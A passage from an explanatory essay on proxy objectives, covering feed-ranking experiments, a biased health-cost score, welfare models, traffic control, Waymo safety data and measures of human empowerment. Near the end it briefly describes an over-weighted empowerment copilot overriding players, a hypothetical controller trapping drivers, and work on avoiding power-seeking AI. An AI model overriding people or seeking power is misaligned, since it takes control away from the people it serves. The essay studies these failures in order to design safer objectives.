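| Gauthier and colleagues, ranking switched on | 1,206 people, about seven weeks | Views on policy and news 0.12 standard deviations more conservative, no change in polarisation | Engagement up 0.14 standard deviations |
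| Gauthier and colleagues, ranking switched off | 3,759 people, about seven weeks | No significant change | No significant change |
| Stray and colleagues, all five rankings together | 9,386 people, up to six months | Gap between feelings about own and other party 1.5 degrees smaller | 22 seconds a day less on Facebook, 12 less on Reddit, 19 more on X |

The degrees come from a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

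Piccardi and colleagues give the clearest evidence that the content of a feed affects how people feel about their opponents, since the effect reversed when they reversed the treatment. It is less certain that engagement ranking is responsible for the hostile posts. In their study, political posts got more engagement than others, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Milli and colleagues, by contrast, found that Twitter's ranking did favour hostility. The two studies defined hostility differently. Milli and colleagues relied on readers' judgement, while Piccardi and colleagues used a model that counted a post as hostile only if it expressed at least four of eight attitudes.

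Gauthier and colleagues offer an explanation for the earlier null result at Meta. When they switched on ranking for people with chronological feeds, those people began to follow more conservative activists. By the end, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Turning the ranking off later would not remove the accounts they had chosen to follow, so an experiment that only turns ranking off can miss its earlier effects. However, most of the people who started with a chronological feed had chosen it, and they may respond differently from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

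The experiment shows that a ranking can change users' political opinions without anyone having decided on their behalf that it should. It does not show that optimising for engagement caused the change, because X's owner can give the ranking other aims, and Gauthier and colleagues warn that their results depend on the owner's preferences. Becoming more conservative is also not a harm in itself.

Stray and colleagues had the largest sample and found the smallest effects. Their overall index of polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which would move the average person from the 50th percentile to the 49th. Of their ten main outcomes, only polarisation, time on the platforms and users' reported experience, which got slightly worse, changed significantly. Wellbeing, empathy for the other side, support for political violence and knowledge of the news did not, even for people whose feeds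 had extra news in them. The extension worked only on desktop computers and gave politicians and publishers no reason to post differently, so the effects might be larger if a platform changed everyone's feed, but nobody has tested that.

The extra time on X is the more surprising result. If X's ranking had already kept people on the site as long as possible, almost any change should have made them leave sooner. At least for these users, X could apparently have increased its proxy slightly while also slightly reducing polarisation.

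### What juries have decided

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing or operating their platforms. Fortune (2026) reported that jurors considered each company's negligence a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman, who said that using social media as a child had addicted her and worsened her mental health. The damages came to $6 million. In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026).

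Later settlements have involved much larger sums. In August, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years to nearly every US state and to limit how teenagers can use Facebook and Instagram, according to The Standard's *What's the latest in US trials* (2026). Both companies deny that their products caused a mental health crisis among young people. At the end of October, a second Los Angeles trial was due to go ahead against Snap alone, after Meta settled with both plaintiffs.

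A jury can find negligence by deciding that a company's conduct contributed substantially to one person's injury, without estimating how much of the injury came from the ranking. The plaintiffs in the second case blame features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026), and a chronological feed can have both. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Found Liable in First Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) described the nine days of deliberation as a sign of how hard it is to determine how much of a young person's distress social media caused. The biggest penalty of the year, $25 billion in New Mexico, concerned misleading statements about privacy and hate speech, so it has little bearing on engagement as an objective.

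### A health score that predicted bills

Hospitals in the United States use risk scores to choose patients for extra support, such as a dedicated nurse. The aim is to find the people who most need care, but one widely used score predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Ziad Obermeyer and co-authors examined this score in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital.

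The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had poorer access to treatment. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. Near the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and co-authors calculated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

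The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a new label (the quantity the model learns to predict) that combined cost with health. In data on 3.7 million insured patients, this reduced the measured bias by 84%. A more accurate model of costs would not have reduced the bias, because it would have reproduced unequal spending more closely.

The cause was the choice of label, so the case is evidence of misspecification. It provides little evidence about optimisation pressure, because nobody gamed the score and no agent searched for loopholes in it. Obermeyer and co-authors compared who was sick with who was selected, but did not follow patients to see how many got worse because they were left out of the programme.

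The new label is still a proxy, because it counts only illnesses that a doctor has recorded. In a related 2024 study, Anna Zink, Obermeyer and Emma Pierson found that a recorded family history of cancer was less informative for Black patients, probably because the records were poorer. Including patients' race helped the model adjust for this and improved its predictions, though many people would consider it fairer to leave race out.

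### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare model

Amsterdam knew about failures of this kind and tried to avoid them when it developed Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved closer investigation. The city left nationality and gender out of the inputs, chose a type of model whose reasoning staff could inspect, paid for outside reviews and consulted a council that represents welfare recipients. The council opposed the project. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw published an account of the project in 2025.

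The model learned from the results of past investigations, a proxy for whether a new application contained a serious error. The first version wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others. The developers reweighted the training cases until the gap had largely closed, and in 2023 the city tried the model on real applications. The city dropped the model after it showed bias against Dutch nationals and women instead, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating.

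One plausible reason is that caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate in the past, so the training data were not a representative sample of the people who now applied. A correction that balanced the old cases might therefore not balance new ones. Chance may also have played a part, because there were few cases in each group. The trial run exposed the fault before the city relied on the model, but it could not settle the recipients' objection to treating applicants as suspects at all.

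In 2025, Britain's tax authority, HMRC, stopped child benefit for about 23,500 families because travel records suggested that they had left the country and not come back. The Detail, a news site in Belfast, and The Guardian found families who had returned by another route, such as a flight to Dublin followed by a drive to Northern Ireland. HMRC apologised and brought back a check against employment records that it had dropped to save time. The system involved no learning and hardly any optimisation, but a missing return record was a poor proxy for emigration, and officials acted on it before asking the families.

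Cases like these become public because something went wrong and somebody complained. Niu treats them as illustrations rather than a representative sample, since many high-stakes government systems are closed to outsiders. They can show how a proxy fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

### Traffic signals that shortened journeys

A proxy can also work as intended. In 2012 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University installed a system called Surtrac at nine junctions in the East Liberty district of Pittsburgh. Cameras detect approaching vehicles, and a computer at each junction plans the green phases to minimise their total delay. It sends neighbouring junctions a forecast of the traffic heading their way and revises the plan every few seconds. Unlike the imaginary city's controller, Surtrac plans from a fixed model of traffic rather than learning a policy by trial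 and error.

Stephen Smith and co-authors tested Surtrac by driving set routes through the district, first under the old signal timings and then under Surtrac. Journeys took about 26% less time on average, and waiting time fell by about 40%. The gain may be partly because the old preset timings were a weak baseline.

The proxy, predicted delay at junctions, worked largely because it was close to the goal. Delay at junctions is most of what makes a short urban journey slow, whereas a comment on Facebook may express friendship or rage. Bad predictions also did little damage, because a new plan replaced the old one within seconds and ordinary limits on the length of a green phase ruled out extreme plans. The researchers timed whole journeys from inside a car, so moving delay to a spot the controller's cameras couldn't see would not have improved the test results.

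The test cars measured only the benefits to drivers, not how long pedestrians waited to cross. The comparison lasted a few weeks, so it could not show whether faster streets would attract more traffic.

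## How much choice may be given up to prevent accidents?

Pittsburgh's signal system could reduce delay only by letting people travel. But a controller designed only to minimise accidents could get the best possible score by keeping every light red, since with no traffic there would be no traffic accidents. Nobody on the council wants that, so the objective must also give some value to travel, and the council has to decide how much.

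Suppose the simulator offers three plans for the coming month:

| Plan | Accidents | Trips | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: keep the present signals and speed limits | 10 | 100,000 | −10 + 100*w* |
| B: lower the limits and give pedestrians more time | 6 | 95,000 | −6 + 95*w* |
| C: keep every light red | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each plan loses one point for every accident and gains a weight $w$ for every thousand trips. Plan C scores highest if $w$ is below 0.063, plan B if it is between 0.063 and 0.8, and plan A if it is above 0.8.

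The weight is easier to judge as the number of trips given up per accident prevented. Moving from A to B prevents four accidents and means giving up 5,000 trips, or 1,250 per accident. Moving from B to C means giving up about 15,800 trips per accident. Plan B is therefore best for anyone who would give up more than 1,250 trips to prevent an accident but fewer than 15,800. Councillors who disagree about the right number can still vote for Plan B if their numbers all fall within that range.

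### A weight or a minimum?

The council could avoid choosing a weight by telling the controller to minimise accidents while allowing at least 90,000 trips. This rules out plan C and selects plan B. It also protects the city from a typing error. A controller that relies on a weight will close the roads if an engineer enters 0.05 instead of 0.5, but one with a minimum can't go below 90,000 trips.

However, a minimum rules out any plan that falls even slightly short, whatever its benefit. Suppose a fourth plan has 4 accidents and 89,000 trips. The minimum excludes it, although it has two fewer accidents than plan B and only 6,000 fewer trips, which many people would consider a fair exchange. A minimum also doesn't reward the controller for allowing more travel than required. If the controller can adjust its plan gradually, it will cut travel to 90,000 trips, even if the last thousand cancelled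 trips prevent only a hundredth of an accident. And on an icy morning, when every plan is more dangerous, the controller must still allow at least 90,000 trips.

A less obvious limitation of weights is that they can never select some compromises. For example, a compromise with 8 accidents and 97,000 trips beats plan A only if $w$ is below 0.67 and beats plan B only if $w$ is above 1, so no weight will select it. A controller that must allow at least 96,000 trips would choose it over plan A. If the council prefers that compromise, it will have to use a minimum number of trips or a more complicated formula.

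Neither method protects particular people. The 5,000 trips that plan B removes might all be trips by residents of one suburb, or by people who walk slowly and have given up on a difficult crossing. The council could set separate minimums for ambulance access and for each district, then use a weight for everything above them. The Nashville speed-limit system was similar, with some values in its reward and others in fixed rules.

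### An exchange rate for risk

Governments already use an explicit exchange rate between money and deaths. The *value of a statistical life* is the total that people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,320 to lower their own risk of dying by 1 in 10,000, the value is $13.2 million. The US Department of Transportation used that figure for 2023 when it judged whether safety measures were worth their cost.

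The council could derive its weight from this figure. If one accident in a hundred kills someone, and we ignore all other injuries and damage, the average accident costs $132,000. If a trip is worth $10 to the person making it, preventing one accident justifies giving up 13,200 trips, and plan B ranks first. If a trip is worth only $5, the number rises to 26,400, and plan C, which closes the city, ranks first.

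The mistake is to use one average value for every trip. People may hardly need the first few thousand trips they give up, but plan C also cancels ambulances and food deliveries. The value of a statistical life has the same limitation, since someone who would accept $1,320 for a tiny extra risk would not accept $13.2 million for certain death. Such exchange rates work for small changes, so the council needs minimums to stop the controller from applying the rates to large ones.

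The figure also involves a judgement about fairness. Richer people can pay more for safety, but the department applies one value to everybody. That value is based on what people would pay to reduce their own risk, which may differ from what a driver owes a pedestrian who gains nothing from the drive.

### Safer miles, but more of them

The council also has to decide whether to count accidents per mile or in total. A passenger mostly cares about the risk per mile, but a child who lives beside the road faces the risk from all the passing traffic. If deaths per mile halve and travel doubles, the number of deaths stays the same.

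Geary and Danks's *Balancing the Benefits of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applies this point to driverless cars. Its example starts with 3 trillion miles of driving a year and one death per 100 million miles, or 30,000 deaths a year. If driverless cars reduce the death rate by 10% but people travel 20% further, deaths rise to 32,400, even though each mile is safer.

They expect people to travel more because of another benefit that advocates promise, which is greater agency, meaning the ability to direct their own lives. Blind and elderly people could go out without arranging for someone to drive them, and commuters could work or sleep on the way. These gains consist largely of extra trips, so the larger they are, the more the added miles offset the lower risk per mile.

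Gilbert models the decision to travel with a simple condition. People take a trip if

$$u \geq \alpha t + f$$

where $u$ is what the trip is worth to them, $t$ is how long it takes, $\alpha$ is the cost of an hour of their time and $f$ is the fare. Suppose a half-hour trip is worth $12 and the fare is $5. Someone whose travel time costs $20 an hour stays at home, because the trip would cost $15 altogether. If she can work in the car, so that an hour costs her only $10, the total falls to $10 and she goes.

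Geary and Danks call this a prima facie tension, not a proof that people can't have both benefits. If cars become safer by a fraction $r$, total crashes rise only when travel grows by more than a factor of $1/(1-r)$. About 11% more travel would cancel a 10% safety gain, but travel would have to more than triple to cancel a 68% gain. Geary and Danks also cite an estimate that more efficient driving could use 20% less fuel, a saving that 25% more driving would cancel.

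They also argue that if driverless cars increased total deaths, society ought to reject them, or at least not adopt them for safety. Their example supports only the weaker claim. The extra 600 billion miles come with 2,400 extra deaths, which is one death per 250 million miles, compared with the one per 100 million that society accepted before. If the old driving was worth its risks, the new driving may be too, provided the extra trips matter as much to people. They might matter more to a blind person who can now travel alone, and less to a commuter who moves further from work.

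Geary and Danks themselves allow for this trade-off. They suggest that regulators could approve cars early for people who can't drive, even if this caused some additional deaths, though it would expose an already disadvantaged group to more risk. Regulators who prioritise safety could instead require cars to be much safer than human drivers, or let the fleet grow only as its safety improves, for instance by allowing another 10,000 cars for each percentage point of improvement.

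### Robotaxis compared with human drivers

There was little evidence on the size of the safety gain in 2019. There is much more now, mainly because Waymo, a sister company of Google, publishes how far its taxis have driven with nobody at the wheel. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its competitors don't, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates. (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers.)

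*Rise of the machines*, by three of the institute's researchers (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024 with human driving in the same urban areas. It left out motorways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time. Companies had to report even trivial scrapes, whereas people often don't report real crashes, so the researchers read each company report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They counted doubtful cases as crashes.

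| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 |
| Crashes with injuries | 0.28 | 1.49 |
| Drove into the back of another vehicle | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| Another vehicle drove into the back | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Crashes involving a cyclist | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Waymo's overall rate was 68% lower than the human rate. The result for cyclists is based on three Waymo crashes, too few to support a conclusion. The reduction varied between cities, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, but this was based on two crashes.

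Waymo reports larger reductions in its own data, which cover 271 million miles up to June 2026. It estimates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The company bases these figures on crash reports that the regulator publishes, so other researchers can check them.

The exact percentage by which Waymo's injury crash rate is below the human rate depends heavily on how the human rate is calculated. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. Waymo adds an allowance for injuries that nobody reported to the police. It also adjusts the rate to match the parts of the city where its taxis drive most, and busy areas tend to have more crashes. Both adjustments are reasonable, and Waymo's own rate was far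 below either benchmark.

Evidence about deaths is much weaker. Human drivers would have only about one fatal crash in the 50 million miles the institute studied, so Waymo's record of none means little. Arizona Daily Star's *Data* (2026) found one death in federal reports on Waymo crashes between June 2025 and May 2026. A motorcyclist had run into the back of a Waymo, fallen into the road and been hit by another car.

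Waymo asks readers to look at crash rates rather than the number of crashes, which will rise as its fleet grows. Crash rates are the right measure of how well its cars drive, but they can't show whether a city with robotaxis has fewer crashes. Teoh and colleagues warn that extra traffic could reduce or even reverse the benefit to the population.

Empty cars are one source of extra traffic. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the study, the Waymo was empty, which partly explains the low injury rate. The share of all Waymo's miles driven empty is unknown. If it was also about half, Waymo had roughly 2.6 crashes per million miles with a passenger on board. That is 37% below the human rate per mile, compared with 68% below when empty miles are counted. The comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, because ordinary taxis also drive around looking for passengers.

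### Should people still be allowed to drive?

If driverless cars are much safer, a council that wants fewer accidents might eventually ask people to stop driving. In *When human beings are like drunk robots* (2017), Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard argued that selling driverless cars is unethical while they are more dangerous than human drivers, but that driving by hand should be illegal once the cars pose less risk to other people. The law already forbids drunk driving because it exposes others to an avoidable risk, and they argued that a sober driver who turns down a safer machine would be doing something similar.

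The size of the risk makes the comparison hard to dismiss. In the institute's study, human drivers crashed about 3.2 times as often per mile as Waymo's cars. The US road safety regulator estimates that a driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.08%, the legal limit in most states, is about four times as likely to crash as a sober one. Jonathan Adkins, head of GHSA, an association of state highway safety offices, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless but accept how many people human drivers kill.

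A ban might also prevent crashes that robotaxis can't avoid by themselves. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was not the main contributor in 54 of its 64 crashes. They relied on descriptions the company submitted, but the high share of rear-end collisions in which someone else hit the Waymo supports their judgment.

The human average, however, includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A careful driver may be much closer to the machine in safety than the average suggests, and a ban would penalise her for what others do. The council could instead require devices that stop drunk people from starting a car, which would reduce the risk and take away much less freedom. The principle behind the ban would also apply to motorcycles, heavy cars and speeds above 20 miles per hour, which all create avoidable risks that most societies allow. In 2020 Julian Müller and Jan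 Gogoll asked in the title of a paper whether manual driving should eventually be outlawed. Any answer needs a standard for how much risk people may impose on one another, and the existence of a safer alternative doesn't provide one.

Some people value driving for its own sake, as a skill or as time away from other people's demands. Many others would mind more about losing control over where and when they travel. A ban on human driving need not take that control away, because passengers can still choose their destinations. But they would depend on whoever runs the cars to accept each trip. A private company might refuse to serve a remote village, and a government might refuse to take people to a protest.

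That dependence matters because travellers know things about their trips that the controller doesn't. A drive across town at midnight might be to buy a hamburger or to see a dying parent. Suppose the council wants 5,000 fewer trips, and the average trip is worth $20 to the person making it. A controller that cancels trips at random destroys about $100,000 of value. If a $2 charge persuades people to drop 5,000 trips instead, the lost trips are worth at most $10,000, because people will pay the charge for any trip worth more than $2 to them. But $2 matters more to some people than to others, so a charge might stop a cleaner from visiting her mother while a wealthy neighbour still drives out for coffee. The council could give every resident some free trips to reduce this unfairness.

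A full ban is also not practical yet. Waymo says the cities where it operates have no appreciable snowfall, so its record can't show how its cars would manage a northern winter. In May 2026 it paused its motorway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites, according to the Arizona Daily Star.

In *Automated cars meet human drivers* (2018), Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids suggest the less drastic approach of using technology to make human driving more like robotic driving. The European Union has taken a step in this direction by requiring new cars to have intelligent speed assistance since July 2024. The system detects the speed limit and either warns a driver who exceeds it or makes the car resist going faster. Drivers can override it or turn it off, but it comes back on the next time they start the car. Someone rushing to hospital can still speed,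 but so can everyone else, so the safety benefit depends on how many people leave the system on.

People may also support a safety rule in general but not want it for themselves. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan found this in six online surveys of Americans for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016). In one, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a driverless car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants liked the idea of other people buying such cars, but preferred a car that would protect them and their families. They also disliked the idea of a law requiring driverless cars to minimise casualties, and said they would be less likely to buy a driverless car if there were one. The researchers concluded that such a law might lead to more deaths overall by delaying the switch to safer cars.

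The respondents were asked about rare, artificial emergencies and had never owned a driverless car, so their answers are poor predictions of what people will buy. They are more useful as a warning that residents could give a council different answers when asked which rule is best for the city and which they would accept for themselves. The council would need both answers before giving the controller an objective.

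### What accident counts leave out

Even a complete record of crashes would miss dangerous driving that doesn't cause one. In November 2026 the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because some had passed school buses that were stopped with their red lights flashing. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of these violations happened after Waymo said it had finished installing a software fix. In Austin, one car paused and then drove on while a pupil was crossing. Waymo says it has improved its cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March.

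Other effects have nothing to do with danger. Gilbert proposes measuring several of them when a company or a city controls the routes of a whole fleet:

| Effect | Proposed measure |
|---|---|
| Air pollution | A penalty for each second near a person, falling with the square of the distance |
| Street markets | Shops that the average pedestrian visits when cars keep interrupting the walk |
| Road wear | The long-run cost of driving on damaged roads, allowing for closures during repairs |
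| Local business | Visits that customers find quick enough to be worth making |
| Access to food | Share of households that would choose a shop with healthy food |

A planner could easily overlook some of the problems that these measures expose. A fleet that always takes the smoothest road spreads wear evenly, which seems fair, but the roads then wear out together and the city has to close many at once for repairs. A slow market street may also lose its customers for good, because people who can visit only a few shops stop coming.

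The measures can conflict. Under the pollution measure, a person 5 metres from an exhaust pipe counts four times as much as a person 10 metres away. This encourages the fleet to avoid crowded streets, which protects more people but may lengthen trips and increase carbon emissions. The few people who live on quiet streets get the traffic instead. Faster access to one shopping street can also take customers from another. Gilbert points out that if the public doesn't decide how to balance such interests, a private company will do it or it will happen by accident.

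Gilbert presents the formulas as rough starting points and argues that measuring an effect crudely is better than ignoring it. He compares them to the Human Development Index, which added health and education to income in comparisons of countries. His argument is convincing for monitoring a fleet. Putting the measures directly into the fleet's objective, as he also proposes, is riskier because the fleet would then search for the easiest ways to raise them.

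The food measure assumes that a household will choose the healthier shop if the journey takes only a little longer than the journey to the nearest unhealthy option. Suppose the limit is 10 extra minutes, the healthy shop is 25 minutes away and a burger bar is 10 minutes away. The controller can meet the limit by cutting the journey to the healthy shop to 20 minutes or by lengthening the journey to the burger bar to 15. Both changes earn the same score, although the first gives the household a better option and the second makes an existing option worse. Gilbert acknowledges that people might see the second approach as paternalistic and as undermining consumers' freedom. Counting trips would not distinguish the two changes either, because the household makes one trip in both cases.

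## Can freedom of choice be written into an objective?

A council that wants to credit the controller for giving a household a better option, but not for making an existing option worse, would have to score what people are able to do, including the trips they never take. It would first have to decide why having options matters. Choice may be valuable for its results, because more options make a resident more likely to find one that suits her. It may also be valuable in itself, if she prefers choosing her own route to having the controller impose the same one. *Freedom of choice* (Klemisch-Ahlert, 1993) compares ways of ranking sets of options in light of these two reasons.

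If only results matter, a set of options $A$ is worth

$$V(A) = \sum_i p_i \max_{x \in A} u_i(x)$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that the resident will turn out to have preferences $i$, and $u_i(x)$ is what option $x$ would then be worth to her. An extra option adds value only if she might one day prefer it to all the others. If choice matters in itself, the formula must also give credit for options she will never pick.

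### Counting options

Pattanaik and Xu (1990) took the second view in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*. They proposed three axioms for deciding which of two sets offers more freedom:

- All sets with a single option offer equal freedom, because none of them offers a choice.
- Two options offer more freedom than either one alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more freedom.

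A resident who can only take the bus is therefore as unfree as one who can only take the tram. If both get a bicycle, they remain equally free under the third axiom. Repeating this step makes all sets of the same size equal, and the second axiom places larger sets above smaller ones. The only ranking that satisfies the axioms is therefore by number of options, which Pattanaik and Xu themselves call naive.

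They also saw its flaw, which is that someone who can already travel in a blue car gains as much freedom from the offer of a red car as from the offer of a train. According to *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025), they later added a measure of how similar two options are, defined independently of anyone's preferences. A council could use that measure to give less weight to the red car, but somebody would have to decide how similar the options are, such as a tram and a bus.

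The economist Amartya Sen objected that options also differ in worth. Three dangerous ways to cross a road hardly give a pedestrian as much freedom as three safe ones. *Spontaneous Economic Order* (2012) lists Sen among several economists who think any judgement about how free people are must take their preferences into account. Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (1994) do this in *Ranking Opportunity Sets*, where they rank sets of options by preferences and freedom of choice together. The council then has to decide how much of one to give up for the other, as it did with trips and accidents.

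### Control measured in bits

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called *empowerment*, which is the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about its later state:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} \; \big[ H(S_T) - H(S_T \mid A) \big]$$

Here $s$ is the present state, $A$ is a sequence of actions and $S_T$ is the state $T$ steps later. $H(S_T)$ is the uncertainty about that state, and $H(S_T \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known. The maximum is over all the ways the agent might choose its actions. If actions fully determine what happens, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach.

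Suppose a resident can reach eight places: five identical cafés, a hospital, a school and a supermarket. She has $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of empowerment, equivalent to three free yes-or-no choices. If the controller closes the roads to four of the cafés, she has four places left, or 2 bits. If it instead cuts off the hospital, the school, the supermarket and one café, she has four identical cafés left, which also gives her 2 bits.

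The first formula gives very different results for the two closures. If she needs the hospital one day in a hundred, and reaching it is then worth 1,000 points to her, she loses an average of 10 points a day when it closes. She loses nothing when four duplicate cafés close. But the council can only calculate this if it knows what residents might need and how badly. Empowerment is attractive to engineers because they can calculate it without that information.

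One advantage of empowerment over counting options is that it measures how much the resident's actions affect where she ends up. If a driverless taxi ignores her instructions and drops her at one of the eight places at random, she could still end up at any of them, but her empowerment is 0 bits because her actions make no difference. A second road to the same café also adds no empowerment.

### Helping without guessing the goal

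An assistant that doesn't know what someone wants can try to infer it from her behaviour, but it may guess wrongly. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained assistants to raise the person's empowerment instead. In one test, heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person on a grid, and the assistant could move the blocks without knowing which square the person wanted to reach. These are the results of 100 trials with the person starting in the centre:

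| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses between two goals, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Guesses between two goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Treats every square as a possible goal | 50% | 2.3 |
| Raises the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The assistants that guessed the person's goal failed when they put a block on the square the person wanted. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further clue. Assistants that raised the person's empowerment were slower but avoided this problem, so this approach is most useful when a wrong guess is likely or would have serious consequences.

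Du and colleagues also tested the idea on 20 people playing a difficult computer game in which they had to land a spacecraft. Each played 50 rounds with an ordinary software copilot and 50 with one that earned a bonus for the player's control. Because true empowerment takes too long to calculate, the bonus used a rough substitute, the spread of positions the craft reached in ten random continuations. Successful landings rose from 17% to 33%, mainly because the second copilot kept the craft steady. Players also rated their control higher with it (4.7 out of 7, compared with 3.6), but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of survey questions.

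When the researchers gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. A craft can go to many places while it is in the air but not after it lands, so the copilot lost options whenever the player succeeded. A traffic controller with the same objective might keep a driver circling a roundabout and never let her park, because she can reach every part of the city from the roundabout. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) considers this perhaps the main risk of maximising empowerment, since pursuing one goal often means giving up the chance to pursue others.

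*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models. Using only existing text, it fine-tunes coding assistants to leave important decisions to the programmer. Simulated programmers solved difficult problems 192% more often with these assistants than with conventionally fine-tuned ones. Real programmers may respond differently, especially if they would rather have the assistant finish the job.

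Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, use a simpler measure, the number of states that another agent can reach. They tested it in three simulated environments where one agent needed another's help, for example to open a door. This measure is easier to calculate because it ignores the other agent's actions, but for the same reason it can't distinguish a passenger who directs a taxi from one who is dropped off at a random place.

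### Keeping other objectives achievable

Another approach asks the agent to preserve its own ability to pursue objectives other than the one it was given. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) introduced this method, which also forms part of the thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In a simplified form, the agent maximises

$$R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \big|$$

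$R$ is the ordinary reward, and $Q_i(s,a)$ is how well the agent could do on the $i$-th alternative objective after taking action $a$. The symbol $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the controller could gain 3 points by having a bridge demolished. This would lower the score it could achieve on two alternative objectives, from 10 to 2 on one and from 10 to 8 on the other. The average change is 5, so with $\lambda = 1$ the controller incurs a penalty of 5, which exceeds the gain of 3, and it leaves the bridge alone. Retiming a signal, which it can easily undo, would incur almost no penalty. Gains in ability also count as changes, so the penalty discourages the controller from acquiring new powers too.

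In small simulated worlds, this penalty was enough to make agents avoid side effects that nobody had listed, even when the alternative objectives were random. The reasoning, according to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), is that an action with large effects on many objectives probably has a large effect on the true one too. The paper's method also adjusts the strength of the penalty while the agent is running, so it can guarantee limits on how often the agent oversteps.

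But the penalty protects people's options only indirectly, by protecting the agent's. A controller that closes a street and can reopen it at any time has lost no options by this measure, although residents can't use the street. The penalty also compares actions with doing nothing, and a traffic signal has no neutral way of doing nothing.

### A measure of human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, bring people's goals back in without trying to find out which goals they actually have. For every goal $g$ that a person might have, the system estimates the probability $V_g$ that she would achieve it if she wanted to, allowing for habits and mistakes. Her power in bits is

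$$W = \log_2 \sum_g V_g^{2}$$

Squaring the probabilities favours reliable options. Two goals she can achieve for certain give her 1 bit. Four goals she can achieve only half the time give her 0 bits, because $4 \times 0.5^2 = 1$ and $\log_2 1 = 0$.

The controller adds up $2^{-W}$ for each person and tries to keep the total low. The full formula also discourages large swings in power over time. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla can each reach two places with certainty, so each contributes 0.5 and the total is 1.5. If the controller takes away Anna's choice, her contribution rises to 1, and no gain to Ben alone can make up for it. But if it also gives Ben and Carla eight places each, the total falls to 1.25, so the controller chooses the plan that leaves Anna with no choice.

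Heitzig and Potham (2026) show how to strengthen this protection in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. If the system adds up $2^{-\xi W}$ instead, gains to $k$ other people who started with 1 bit can't compensate for one person losing their last bit as long as $k \leq 2^{\xi} - 1$. To protect Anna against the gains of a million other residents, $\xi$ must be about 20. A resident with 2 bits then counts about a millionth as much as a resident with 1 bit, so the controller would ignore almost everyone except the least free. Heitzig and Potham concede that such strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

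They also want the system to maximise power only *softly*, choosing better actions more often but not always. At the setting in their 2025 experiment, an action that halves the system's expected long-run total is 32 times as likely as the alternative. They argue that any formula will miss some aspects of power, and that full optimisation might drive those aspects to very bad levels. But soft maximisation also means the system will sometimes choose an action it rates as bad. In one example, a robot that holds a switch capable of destroying the world has a small chance of pressing it.

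The experiment used a small grid with one simulated person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way without being told where the person wanted to go. This shows that the objective can produce a sequence of helpful steps. The experiment could not test how the formula divides power between people, because it included only one person.

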